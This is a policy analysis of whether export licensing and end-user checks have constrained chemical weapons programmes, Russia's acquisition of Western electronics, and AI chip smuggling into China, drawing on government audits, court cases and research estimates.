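The 1991 ceasefire terms required Iraq to give up its chemical weapons, and UN inspectors destroyed what they found. From 1996, Iraq and exporting governments also had to notify the UN of sales of dual-use goods. Charles Duelfer's 2004 report for the CIA concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The report found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed production.

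Ordinary export licensing was probably a small part of what stopped the programme. Iraq had lost most of its oil revenue to the embargo, which also did great harm to ordinary Iraqis, and it had inspectors in the country until 1998. It could still get forbidden goods. In January 2003 the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, reported that Iraq had imported 380 rocket engines despite the sanctions, so it could probably have bought some precursors too. Duelfer's view was that Saddam Hussein put ending sanctions first and hoped to rebuild afterwards. If so, the controls worked mainly because Iraq had a lot to lose if it was caught, and they might have stopped working once the embargo ended.

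### Syria's suppliers

Syria bought chemicals from British firms before Britain controlled their export. In 2014 the foreign secretary, William Hague, told parliament in his *Statement on the Historical Role of UK Companies* that Syria had probably used them to make nerve agents. Syria received several hundred tonnes of one industrial chemical in 1983 and several hundred more in 1985. Britain began controlling that chemical in July 1985. In 1986 Syria received several hundred tonnes of a closely related chemical, which Britain did not control until June of that year.

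This looks like substitution, with the buyer switching to a chemical that was not yet listed, though Hague's statement gives no reason for the change. Hague made the sales public about 30 years later, and only after Syria had joined the convention and given the OPCW a confidential list of the countries that had supplied it. The disclosure was therefore prompted by a treaty declaration rather than by export licensing.

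By 2003 Britain had a catch-all rule, but it still allowed a sale of ventilation fans to Syria. The fans were not on any list, and the exporter asked officials about them. The officials examined the order as if it needed a licence and found insufficient grounds to refuse it. According to Hague, Syria appears to have put the fans in a chemical weapons facility. The exporter had followed the procedure, but the government didn't know enough about the buyer. Even if Britain had refused the sale, the no undercut rule would not have obliged any other member to consult it before selling Syria the same fans.

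Britain also approved seven licences between 2004 and 2012 for two dual-use chemicals that Syria could have used to make sarin. It approved the last two in January 2012, after the civil war had begun. The UK government's *Statement on exports to Syria* (2013) says that the exporter and the buyer had demonstrated a civilian use, finishing aluminium for showers and window frames. Britain revoked those two licences that June, after the EU tightened its sanctions, and the goods never left the country. The government said this "shows that the system works".

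This case offers little evidence that export licensing stopped a chemical weapons programme. The exporter happened not to ship during the five months when it could have, and then the rules changed. Officials had not discovered anything new about the buyer. A committee of MPs called the 2012 approvals "irresponsible" and the five earlier ones "highly questionable", the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Arms Exports and Arms Control* (2013), the committee's chair, John Stanley, pointed out that revoking a licence does nothing about goods already shipped. He wanted more caution in granting licences, because nobody can predict what an authoritarian government will do later.

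The five earlier approvals may have done no harm. Hague's review of the files did not include them among the exports that Syria had probably diverted. But ministers refused to name the exporters publicly, so the MPs could not question them in open session.

The Belgian case involved isopropanol, a common solvent that is also a sarin precursor. From September 2013, EU sanctions required a licence to export concentrated isopropanol to Syria. Bellingcat's *Belgium Illegally Shipped 96 Tonnes of Sarin Precursor to Syria* (2018) describes how journalists and researchers used UN trade statistics and freedom of information requests to uncover a customs prosecution of three Flemish companies. In February 2019, an Antwerp court convicted the companies over exports of 168 tonnes.

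The punishments were not much larger than Melchemie's $50,000 fine in 1986. According to Duane Morris' *Belgium* (2019), a law firm's note on the case, the court suspended most of the fines, leaving the companies to pay €200,000 between them. One manager received a four-month suspended sentence and another a 12-month prison sentence. The offence was exporting without a licence, so the convictions don't show what Syria did with the solvent.

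Customs officers had found that trade themselves, but they missed at least one other shipment. TRIAL International's *German and Belgian prosecutors urged to shed light on exports* (2019) reports that three campaign groups asked Belgian and German customs about chemicals with both pharmaceutical and weapons uses that were sent to Syria in 2014. Both authorities said they knew nothing about the exports.

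Licensing may have slowed Syria's purchases and raised their price, but it did not stop the programme. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed hundreds of people.

### What Syria kept

Syria joined the convention the following month, under threat of American air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries removed and destroyed them under OPCW supervision. This reduced Syria's chemical weapons capability much faster than export controls had.

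It was also incomplete. Syrian forces used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and investigators attributed to them several chlorine attacks from 2014 onwards. The use of chlorine was displacement to another method, but chlorine usually kills far fewer people than sarin, so the displacement probably cancelled only a small part of the benefit.

The OPCW's inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration almost from the start. OPCW (2024) reported 19 unresolved issues after 11 years of questions, including significant amounts of chemical weapons that Syria might not have declared. But the inspectors depended on the Syrian government's cooperation and could not settle the matter until that government fell in December 2024. A year later, the OPCW's director-general told members that new evidence confirmed a deliberate deception.

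Syria had declared only four of the 19 sites that inspectors visited between March and September 2025. In October 2025 a UK government statement described evidence of a highly toxic nerve agent at an undeclared site. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to the Associated Press (2026). UN Geneva (2026) reported that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta.

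The new Syrian government declared 42 of the bombs and destroyed them in August. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) calls this the first such effort since 2014. The OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said on 24 November that a team had identified more suspected equipment earlier that month, according to Syria's state news agency (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

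Nobody knows how many chemical weapons remain in Syria. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Arms Control Today (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*) that he does not expect the country's declaration ever to be completely accurate. In late 2025, inspectors still could not safely reach suspected sites around Latakia, in the north-west. Experts quoted in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) warn that other weapons may be buried or vulnerable to theft. Export licensing cannot address finished weapons that are already in the country.

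### Aum Shinrikyo

The Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The two attacks killed more than 20 people and injured thousands. Aum had bought its chemicals through companies it controlled, mostly from ordinary Japanese suppliers, and had built a plant meant to produce tonnes of sarin.

Japan belonged to the Australia Group throughout, but export controls apply only to goods that leave a country. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, and it might not have exposed Aum Shinrikyo's purchases anyway, because its declarations for bulk chemicals cover producers and international trade, not domestic customers. Japan had no law against making sarin until April 1995, a month after the Tokyo subway attack.

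The controls completely missed Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme. Poor chemistry and late publicity limited the death toll. The plant leaked and never worked as intended. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that police had found traces of sarin in soil near the cult's buildings. Alarmed, Aum destroyed most of its stock, and the sarin it later used in Tokyo was a hurried, impure batch. Sales records could have given an earlier warning than the contaminated soil if anyone had been required to report large orders from new companies.

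### The Islamic State

The Islamic State captured large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, including factories, university laboratories and stores of industrial chemicals. It used chlorine as a weapon and made its own mustard gas. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW found it responsible for a mustard gas attack on the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015.

Chlorine is on none of the convention's schedules, and listing it would be impractical because cities need it to disinfect drinking water. The convention bans its use as a weapon, which allows prosecution but does not prevent people from obtaining it. Export licensing does not solve this problem either, because the group took over goods that lawful buyers had already imported or made.

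Controls may still have restricted what the group could make. Its mustard gas was crude, and investigators have not attributed any nerve agent attack to it. But a shortage of skilled chemists would explain this equally well, as would air strikes and American forces' capture of the programme's head in early 2016. The loss of Mosul and Raqqa in 2017 ended large-scale production, which had taken place there.

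### The agents added in 2019

In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of chemical weapons. In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after contact with a discarded bottle of the agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

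Export controls were unlikely to prevent the Novichok poisoning in Salisbury in March 2018, because Russia has its own chemical industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules also did not list the agent. In November 2019 the convention's members agreed to add Novichoks and another group of nerve agents to Schedule 1, the first additions since they drew up the lists. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the poisoning.

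Two months later someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was not itself on the list. Makers of designer precursors exploit the same gap in drug controls. The gap matters less for weapons, because the convention already bans any poison intended as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. Listing a chemical adds declaration duties and trade limits, which constrain honest governments and companies far more than a secret state laboratory.

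### Treaties, deterrence or licensing?

Far fewer countries have chemical weapons than in the 1980s, and since July 2023 the OPCW has verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. Export licensing contributed little to most of this. Russia and the United States held more than nine tenths of the declared weapons, and both had produced them domestically. They gave them up under agreements with each other and then under the convention.

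Those agreements were easier to reach because chemical weapons had lost military value. Modern soldiers have masks and protective suits, so gas mostly slows both armies down, and precise conventional weapons do more damage. This applies less to governments that fight rebels or their own citizens, who have no protection. The Syrian government evidently still found gas useful. It gave up its declared stocks because it feared American bombs, which is evidence for deterrence rather than for export licensing or treaty lists.

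The case that licensing hindered weapons programmes is stronger for countries that had to import what they needed. The 1984 curbs raised Iraq's costs and slowed its procurement. When Libya joined the convention in 2004, it declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas, roughly what Iraq had made every ten days in 1987, although Libya had spent far longer on its programme than Iraq took to build Samarra. But American threats and the scandal over Rabta also held Libya back, so its small stockpile doesn't show how much of the delay came from licensing.

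Defenders of licensing also say that applications give warning, because buyers have to state who they are and what they want. This warning can be of little use when officials know nothing else about the buyer, as with the fans of 2003. Ministers had the warning about the chlorine plant at Falluja and approved the deal anyway.

On this evidence, treaties and threats explain most of the decline in the number of arsenals, while licensing probably delayed the programmes that depended on imports. The Australia Group could help establish how long the delays lasted by publishing licence refusals from the 1980s and 1990s with company names removed. Researchers could then compare the refusals with the purchases Iraq, Libya and Syria later admitted.

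### The objection from developing countries

An Australia Group member can refuse to sell a reactor vessel to a country that has joined the convention, declared its chemical plants and accepted inspections. Developing countries have complained about such refusals since the convention was being negotiated. Brockmann reports that non-aligned states thought Article XI, which promises members economic and technical development, would prohibit these barriers to the chemical trade. The group chooses its own members and deliberates in private, and some outsiders see it as a cartel.

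The group replies that its guidelines do not aim to impede trade that could not contribute to weapons. In a 2002 statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, its members added that licensing lets lawful trade grow "unhampered by proliferation fears". This is partly right, since a company may be more willing to sell to a country whose government will stop the goods from being resold. But the benefit goes mainly to countries that the members already trust. The critics rarely say how much trade the lists have prevented. A first estimate could use the share of applications that each government refuses and how long it takes to approve the rest.

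Syria is the best argument for licensing sales to countries that have already joined the convention. It hid weapons from inspectors for 11 years while it was a member, so membership alone cannot prove that a buyer is safe. That justifies checking buyers, but not necessarily letting a group that most developing countries have no part in decide what to control.

The complaint has gained political support. China proposed resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology at the UN General Assembly in 2021, 2022 and 2024, and all three passed. Many states understood them as criticism of the Australia Group and similar bodies. None of the group's 42 member countries voted in favour, but India, which joined in 2018, abstained each time. Kazakhstan, the only non-member that has formally pledged to follow the group's rules, voted for all three.

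## Do end-user checks catch diverted goods?

Export licensing works only if officials can find out who the buyers are and how they will use the goods. End-user checks expose some front companies and missing goods, but officials visit very few buyers and mostly choose suspicious ones, so the results can't show how much diversion the checks miss. Russia's purchases since 2022 suggest that the checks miss a lot. Russia still gets Western electronics through intermediaries, though it gets less than before the war and pays more.

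### Following one order

Suppose a distributor abroad orders 10,000 chips from an American company and says they are for a local maker of hospital scanners. The distributor actually plans to send them to an arms factory in a country under embargo.

The distributor first signs an end-user certificate declaring the goods, the final user and the purpose. Officials can compare the certificate with what a scanner maker would plausibly need, and prosecutors can bring charges over a false statement. But all the information comes from the buyer and can be false, as it was in some of Iraq's purchases in the 1980s.

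Next, the exporter and officials compare the names with lists of known or suspected offenders. The State Department's watch list for arms exports has about 295,000 entries. Officials reviewed 173,514 name matches in fiscal year 2025, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the department's annual report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Screening can catch a distributor that has offended before under the same name, but not a company founded last month. Specialists told GAO that when the government blacklists one of Russia's suppliers, another takes its place.

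If the chips need a licence, officials can use intelligence and past applications to judge whether the buyer's story makes sense, but they still have to take the buyer's intentions on trust. The Commerce Department, which licenses dual-use exports, processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking an average of 62 days each, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. Many ordinary chips need no licence for most countries, so officials might never see this order.

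In a doubtful case, an official may visit before the department decides on the application. The official might find an empty office, or a scanner maker that has never heard of the distributor. A real business with a plausible need will pass, whatever it intends to do later. The department completed only 54 of these visits in fiscal 2025, roughly one for every 560 applications.

When chips leave the country, customs officers can check the contents against the export declaration and stop the shipment. They can see the shipment's next destination but not any later ones. Chips are small and easy to smuggle, and those made in Asia may never pass through American customs. Manufacturers also have no duty to know every customer after the first sale.

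Finally, an official may visit the scanner maker after delivery and count the chips. The visit can show directly that goods are missing, but it works better for a large machine tool than for chips, which the owner may claim to have already built into scanners and sold. It also proves only where the goods were that day. Smugglers of AI servers have allegedly defeated some inspections.

### Two inspection programmes

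The Commerce Department checks buyers of dual-use goods and many firearms, while the State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks buyers of military goods. The Commerce ratings in the table come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's 2026 audit of enforcement by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which covered checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. The other figures are for fiscal 2025.

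| | Commerce Department | Blue Lantern |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 1,840 completed, in 73 countries | More than 390 started, in 82 countries |
| Timing | 97% after shipment | Before the licence, before shipment or after it |
| Results | 6% unfavourable, 14% "unverified" | 27% unfavourable |
| Usual inspectors | Export control officers posted abroad | Diplomats |

Commerce rates a check "unverified" when the inspector can't complete it, for example because the company refuses to cooperate. Blue Lantern counts refusals as unfavourable, and they were the most common reason for that rating in 2025, with 55 cases. Blue Lantern's 27 per cent is therefore more comparable to Commerce's combined figure of 20 per cent than to the 6 per cent.

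Neither figure is mainly a count of missing goods. Other reasons for unfavourable Blue Lantern results included bad information about the foreign company (29 cases), no proof that the company existed (9) and poor storage security (5). The cases closest to diversion were the 20 in which inspectors could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods. Blue Lantern's unfavourable rate was more than a third in 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

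GAO reported that Commerce had 11 posts abroad for export control officers in October 2024. If it still had 11 the next year, each officer averaged nearly 150 checks, or about three a week, alongside other duties. Most of Africa and the Western Hemisphere had no officer, though two thirds of the countries where American firearms are most likely to be diverted are in those regions. To check goods there, Commerce sent agents from the United States on two-week trips or asked diplomats to do a check as a favour.

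Some of those helpers had a conflict of interest. In 11 of the 14 firearms checks that trade-promotion officers carried out between fiscal 2021 and 2023, an officer involved also had the job of recruiting foreign businesses to attend an American gun trade show. In two cases the officer signed up the buyers for the show while checking them. The State Department's Office of Inspector General also saw a check that broke the department's guidance, partly because the diplomats who do the checks had no standard training.

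The record on China is worse. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts to Combat* (2026), the department approved 642 post-shipment checks on 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024, or one for every 14,600. Low coverage alone proves little, because most American exports are outside Commerce's authority or, like farm goods, pose little risk, as the department argued when the Russia audit made a similar comparison. But 99 of the 642 checks were still open, and inspectors had never carried out 23 of those. Managers found out only when the auditors told them. Their computer system can't send a reminder when a check is overdue.

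### Why an unfavourable rate is not a diversion rate

Suppose 10,000 shipments leave a country in a year. Risky buyers receive 500 of them and divert 20 per cent, which is 100 shipments. Ordinary buyers receive the other 9,500 and divert 1 per cent, or 95. The true diversion rate is 195 in 10,000, just under 2 per cent.

Officials have time for 100 visits and sensibly make them all to risky buyers. They find 20 diversions and report an unfavourable rate of 20 per cent. That is about ten times the true rate, but they have found only a tenth of the diverted shipments. If they split the next year's visits evenly between risky and other buyers, they would expect to find only 10 or 11 diversions. The reported rate would fall by almost half even though buyers were diverting as much as before.

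Errors can also make the rate too low. Inspectors who miss half the diversions they visit would report 10 per cent when the true rate is 20. Poor targeting has a similar effect, and the Commerce Department's targeting was haphazard. Its Office of Inspector General interviewed the eight specialists who chose the Russia-related checks, and most did not know or use the department's targeting guide. One searched the past 12 months of shipments, while another went back five years.

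American firearms exports show how much the results of end-user checks depend on which buyers are checked. The State Department rated 73 per cent of its firearms checks favourable in fiscal 2017–19. The Commerce Department took over most of these exports in 2020 and rated 92 per cent favourable in 2021–23. Buyers are unlikely to have become that much more honest. Most of State's checks included a visit before the licence decision, when doubtful buyers had not yet been screened out, while most of Commerce's took place after shipment. State also did more of its checks in Africa, where its unfavourable rate was highest.

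Regional rates are even less reliable because they are based on few checks. Blue Lantern's unfavourable rate in South and Central Asia jumped from about 17 per cent in 2024 to 50 per cent in 2025, but the region accounted for about 16 of the checks that State started in 2025, or 4 per cent.

Random checks would give a better estimate. If Commerce chose 300 of its 1,840 annual checks at random from all controlled shipments and found six diversions, it could estimate the rate of detectable diversion at between roughly 0.7 and 4.3 per cent. It would make fewer visits to suspicious buyers, but it would learn whether diversion was rising or falling. The estimate would still leave out goods that the buyer moved after the visit.

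### Western electronics in Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain and others restricted sales of electronics and machinery to it. They later listed 50 high-priority product categories, from chips to machine tools, that Russia wanted for weapons. The US Commerce Department refuses licences to export these goods to Russia, so its inspectors mostly look for buyers in other countries who might send the goods on to Russia.

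*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of how much of the trade moved. It uses Russian customs records up to December 2023 and a difference-in-differences design. Imports of banned products from the countries that had banned them fell by 55 per cent compared with other imports. Imports of the same products from countries friendlier to Russia, such as China and Turkey, rose by nearly 150 per cent. Total imports of the banned products fell by 27 per cent.

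Egorov and colleagues conclude that rerouting offset about half of the loss. The true displacement share may be lower, because the 55 per cent loss applies only to the banned sources. If those sources had supplied 80 per cent of the products before the war, the direct loss would have been 44 per cent of all imports, and other routes would have replaced only about two fifths of it.

Russian customs records give both the country that shipped the goods and the country that made them. About two thirds of the increase in imports from friendly countries consisted of goods made in the countries that had banned their sale. This was evasion rather than substitution, and end-user checks are meant to stop it. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) found signs of several methods in trade data, including the use of intermediaries and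 shipments that never reached the country on their papers. Officials could look for the same mismatches instead of relying on visits.

The evidence for later years is thinner. KSE Institute (2026), part of the Kyiv School of Economics, notes that no comprehensive Russian customs data exist after 2023, so researchers depend on what other countries report selling to Russia. Using such data, GAO found that inflation-adjusted sales of the high-priority goods fell from $12.2 billion in 2021 to $7.3 billion in 2022, then rose to $8.2 billion in 2023. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, report that imports were down by more than half for an extended period and have not returned to pre-war levels. China's share rose from between 25 and 30 per cent to about 75 per cent. The exception is computer-controlled machine tools and their parts, which Russia now imports more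 of than before the war.

*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) reports a less favourable result, finding that countries outside the sanctions had fully replaced Russia's lost imports for two thirds of strategic products. This is compatible with a large overall fall if the products Russia could not replace were the most valuable, because a count of products gives a cheap connector as much weight as an advanced processor.

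### Higher prices

Russia pays more for restricted goods, though estimates of the increase vary widely. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) found that prices rose even in countries that had imposed no sanctions. *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports Bank of Finland research which found that Chinese prices for controlled goods rose 87 per cent for Russia between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for similar goods sold elsewhere.

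When prices rise, spending on imports can suggest that supply has recovered even though fewer goods are arriving. According to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, Russia spent 76 per cent more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but received 13 per cent fewer. The average price had therefore doubled (1.76 ÷ 0.87 = 2.02).

Risinger and Hilgenstock found that Russia paid about 300 per cent more than China's other customers in 2025. But Russia already paid extra in 2021, and its average premium across all suppliers was below 50 per cent for most of the war. They warn that the results depend heavily on method and don't claim that the controls caused the premium. The war could also have caused it, because a country expanding its arms industry will pay more for urgent orders with or without sanctions.

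### Did Russia make fewer weapons?

None of these studies measures weapons output. Egorov and colleagues found that firms that had relied on the banned imports lost 14 per cent of their revenue compared with similar firms. Firms that had ever taken part in military procurement also lost revenue. But Russia could have given scarce parts to its most important weapons factories and left other firms to bear the losses.

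Russia's arms industry expanded during the war, and Ukrainian authorities still regularly find Western parts in Russian weapons. The industry might have grown faster without export controls. State Department officials told GAO that Russia relies on decades-old equipment and lower-quality munitions from Iran and North Korea because it can't get enough modern parts. That is plausible, but heavy wartime losses would also have forced Russia to use old stock and buy abroad.

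### Denial, delay, cost and intelligence

Russia's imports of the banned products fell by about a quarter even after rerouting, so the controls did deny it some goods. End-user checks probably caused little of this drop. Most of it came from Western companies that stopped selling directly to Russia, while indirect trade, which the checks are supposed to catch, grew. Commerce estimates that in 2023 Russia obtained $5 billion less of the critical goods than it wanted, but this depends on a guess about how much it wanted.

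The delay was fairly short for some suppliers. GAO reports that exports of controlled products to Russia from China, Hong Kong and India dropped after the invasion but were back at pre-war levels by early 2023. Losing up to a year's normal supply can matter a great deal in a war, but nobody has shown how many fewer missiles or drones Russia made as a result.

Higher prices alone would not have stopped production. Prices for controlled goods rose by an average of 75 per cent between 2021 and 2024, according to data from 14 countries reported by Ukrinform. If that increase applied to the $8.2 billion of high-priority goods that Russia bought in 2023, Russia paid about $3.5 billion extra. Its National Wealth Fund held about $146 billion late that year. Parts are also only a fraction of a weapon's cost. If electronics made up 5 per cent of a missile's cost, quadrupling their price would raise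 the total by 15 per cent.

The checks themselves seem most useful for gathering intelligence. A failed visit gives investigators a company name, an address and a set of shipping papers, even if the goods are long gone. Of the 38 unfavourable Russia-related checks, 31 led to a preliminary investigation. But that information loses value quickly, because a front company can close and reopen under another name. After 23 of the 94 unverified checks, Commerce took more than a year to put the company on its watch list, with a longest delay of 706 days, and in 15 cases it never did. Commerce could make its existing checks more useful by listing these companies within days, as its own officials say it should.

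## How much of the US ban on AI chip sales to China was evaded?

End-user checks have missed many AI chips smuggled into China. By the end of 2025, smuggled chips probably provided about a third of the country's AI computing capacity, though the share could be anywhere from a fifth to more than half. China probably still had much less capacity than it would have without the controls, even though its companies also rented chips abroad, bought weaker ones made for the Chinese market and bought from Chinese suppliers.

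### The rules, 2022 to 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tightened the rules, loosened them and tightened them again.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Sellers need a licence to send China the most advanced AI chips |
| October 2023 | The rule covers more chips and, from November, Chinese-owned companies outside China |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule extends licensing worldwide, but BIS announces in May that it won't enforce it |
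| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip |
| July 2025 | The United States allows H20 sales again, and China then restricts imports |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider licences for the stronger H200 case by case |
| May 2026 | BIS says that Chinese-owned companies abroad still need a licence |
| November 2026 | The rules cover remote use of chips, and sales to five more countries need a licence |

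Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, developed the H20 to comply with the export limits in place after the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The H20 was later banned from sale to China, but the Trump administration reversed the ban after three months (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters may send China no more than half as many of a chip as they ship to American users. An independent American laboratory must test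 samples before export, and the buyer must screen remote users. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them.

It is unclear whether Chinese-owned companies could legally buy AI chips abroad without a licence between May 2025 and May 2026. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for these companies to a new section of the regulations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then said it would not enforce that rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) maintains that the 2023 requirement applied throughout. But NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says the administration "left the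 door open" that year, and that it is unclear how many chips sellers exported. Those sales count as evasion only if the 2023 requirement still applied.

The November 2026 rule deals with computing that Chinese companies rent. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers need a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 Nvidia H100s at about 15,800 units each. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to American-owned buyers. Data centres already above the threshold have until February 2027 to get a licence.

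### Two ways to count smuggled chips

The most detailed estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It estimates that smugglers had moved chips with the computing capacity of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about as much computing capacity as xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time.

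The estimate combines two models. One starts with reported diversions:

smuggled computing = alleged diversions × share that really reached China ÷ share detected

Epoch AI's list of cases, taken from indictments and news investigations, adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that the reports are about 80 per cent accurate and discounts some cases further because a missing chip may not have gone to China. It then assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about 25 per cent of all diversion, which brings the estimate to about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The 25 per cent figure is informed by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

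The other model starts with dealers in China, where selling the chips is legal and dealers can look for customers fairly openly:

smuggled chips = number of dealers × chips sold per dealer ÷ share of the trade that goes through dealers

Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 dealers each sold roughly 200 to 12,000 chips in 2024, and that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips passed through them. If 75 dealers sold 1,560 chips each, they sold 117,000, and dividing by 0.82 gives a total of about 143,000 smuggled chips. For 2024 and 2025 together, the model gives 700,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate could be too high if several brokers advertise the same stock.

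The two results are close, but the models are not fully independent. For example, the Financial Times found more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips on sale in China in mid-2025, and some of those chips may also appear in the list of diversions. Epoch AI combines the models by averaging random draws from each, which narrows the range. The combined range starts at 290,000, while the separate models' ranges start at 180,000 and 230,000. If both models share the same errors, the range should be wider, perhaps 200,000 to 2 million.

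### How much goes undetected

The detection rate is the largest source of uncertainty in the diversion model. Epoch AI's main text gives it a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 per cent.

A median of 530,000 at a detection rate of 25 per cent implies that the model counts about 130,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents as real and delivered. The table shows that number divided by other detection rates. The last column assumes China had another 1.2 million H100-equivalents from lawful imports and its own factories, as Epoch AI's other figures imply.

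| Share of diversion detected | Smuggled, H100-equivalents | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million | 52% |
| 25% | 530,000 | 31% |
| 60% | 220,000 | 15% |
| 80% | 165,000 | 12% |

The discrepancy between the text and the footnote therefore affects only the low end. At an 80 per cent detection rate, the estimate is smaller than the raw total of the allegations, because the discount for false or failed cases is larger than the addition for undetected ones. The dealer model doesn't use the detection rate, so the combined estimate changes less than the figures in the table do.

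Two alleged schemes, involving Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up nearly 90 per cent of the diversions on the list, so any estimate of the detection rate depends mainly on a guess about how many other schemes of that size exist. If the rate is 25 per cent, undetected smuggling comes to about 400,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times the alleged Supermicro scheme. Nvidia and the server makers ought to notice customers that large, so the rate may be higher than 25 per cent for large schemes, though it could easily be lower for small ones.

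### Other estimates

In an earlier estimate, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at about 140,000, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025). Its model covered both shell companies that buy small lots from resellers and front companies that buy in bulk by posing as cloud providers. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent of the AI training computing power China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent. As a rough check, CNAS found 132 online listings for restricted chips in China, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s.

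Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 169,000 chips is similar, but its dealer model borrows many of CNAS's assumptions. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, also started from the CNAS figure and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years. Epoch AI's total is higher partly because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which are much faster than H100s. Because the three estimates share assumptions, they support each other less than independent estimates would.

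C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, counted only what it could find in documents. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found trade records of 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together these equal 0.6 per cent of the value of the alleged Supermicro scheme. They are good evidence of the routes smugglers use but weak evidence of the total, which C4ADS says is almost certainly larger.

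SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reaching China, according to a news site's summary of its data (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). That is just over a million H100s if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling. The figure may include most of 2026, and the summary doesn't explain how SemiAnalysis reached it.

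### Supermicro and Megaspeed

American prosecutors have charged several employees of Supermicro, a US server maker, with diverting servers containing $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through an intermediary company. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and that most of the servers the intermediary ordered at the defendants' direction went there.

If the charges are true, the first check, in which the seller verifies its buyers, failed because the seller's own employees were running the scheme and choosing the front company. According to the indictment, the intermediary could not store or use the servers it was buying. Someone outside the sales team could have found that out by comparing the orders with the intermediary's buildings and power supply. BIS eventually put a hold on shipments to the intermediary, well before the indictment became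 public.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia counted the chips at Megaspeed's sites, it found about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI estimates that between 0 and 50,000 reached China.

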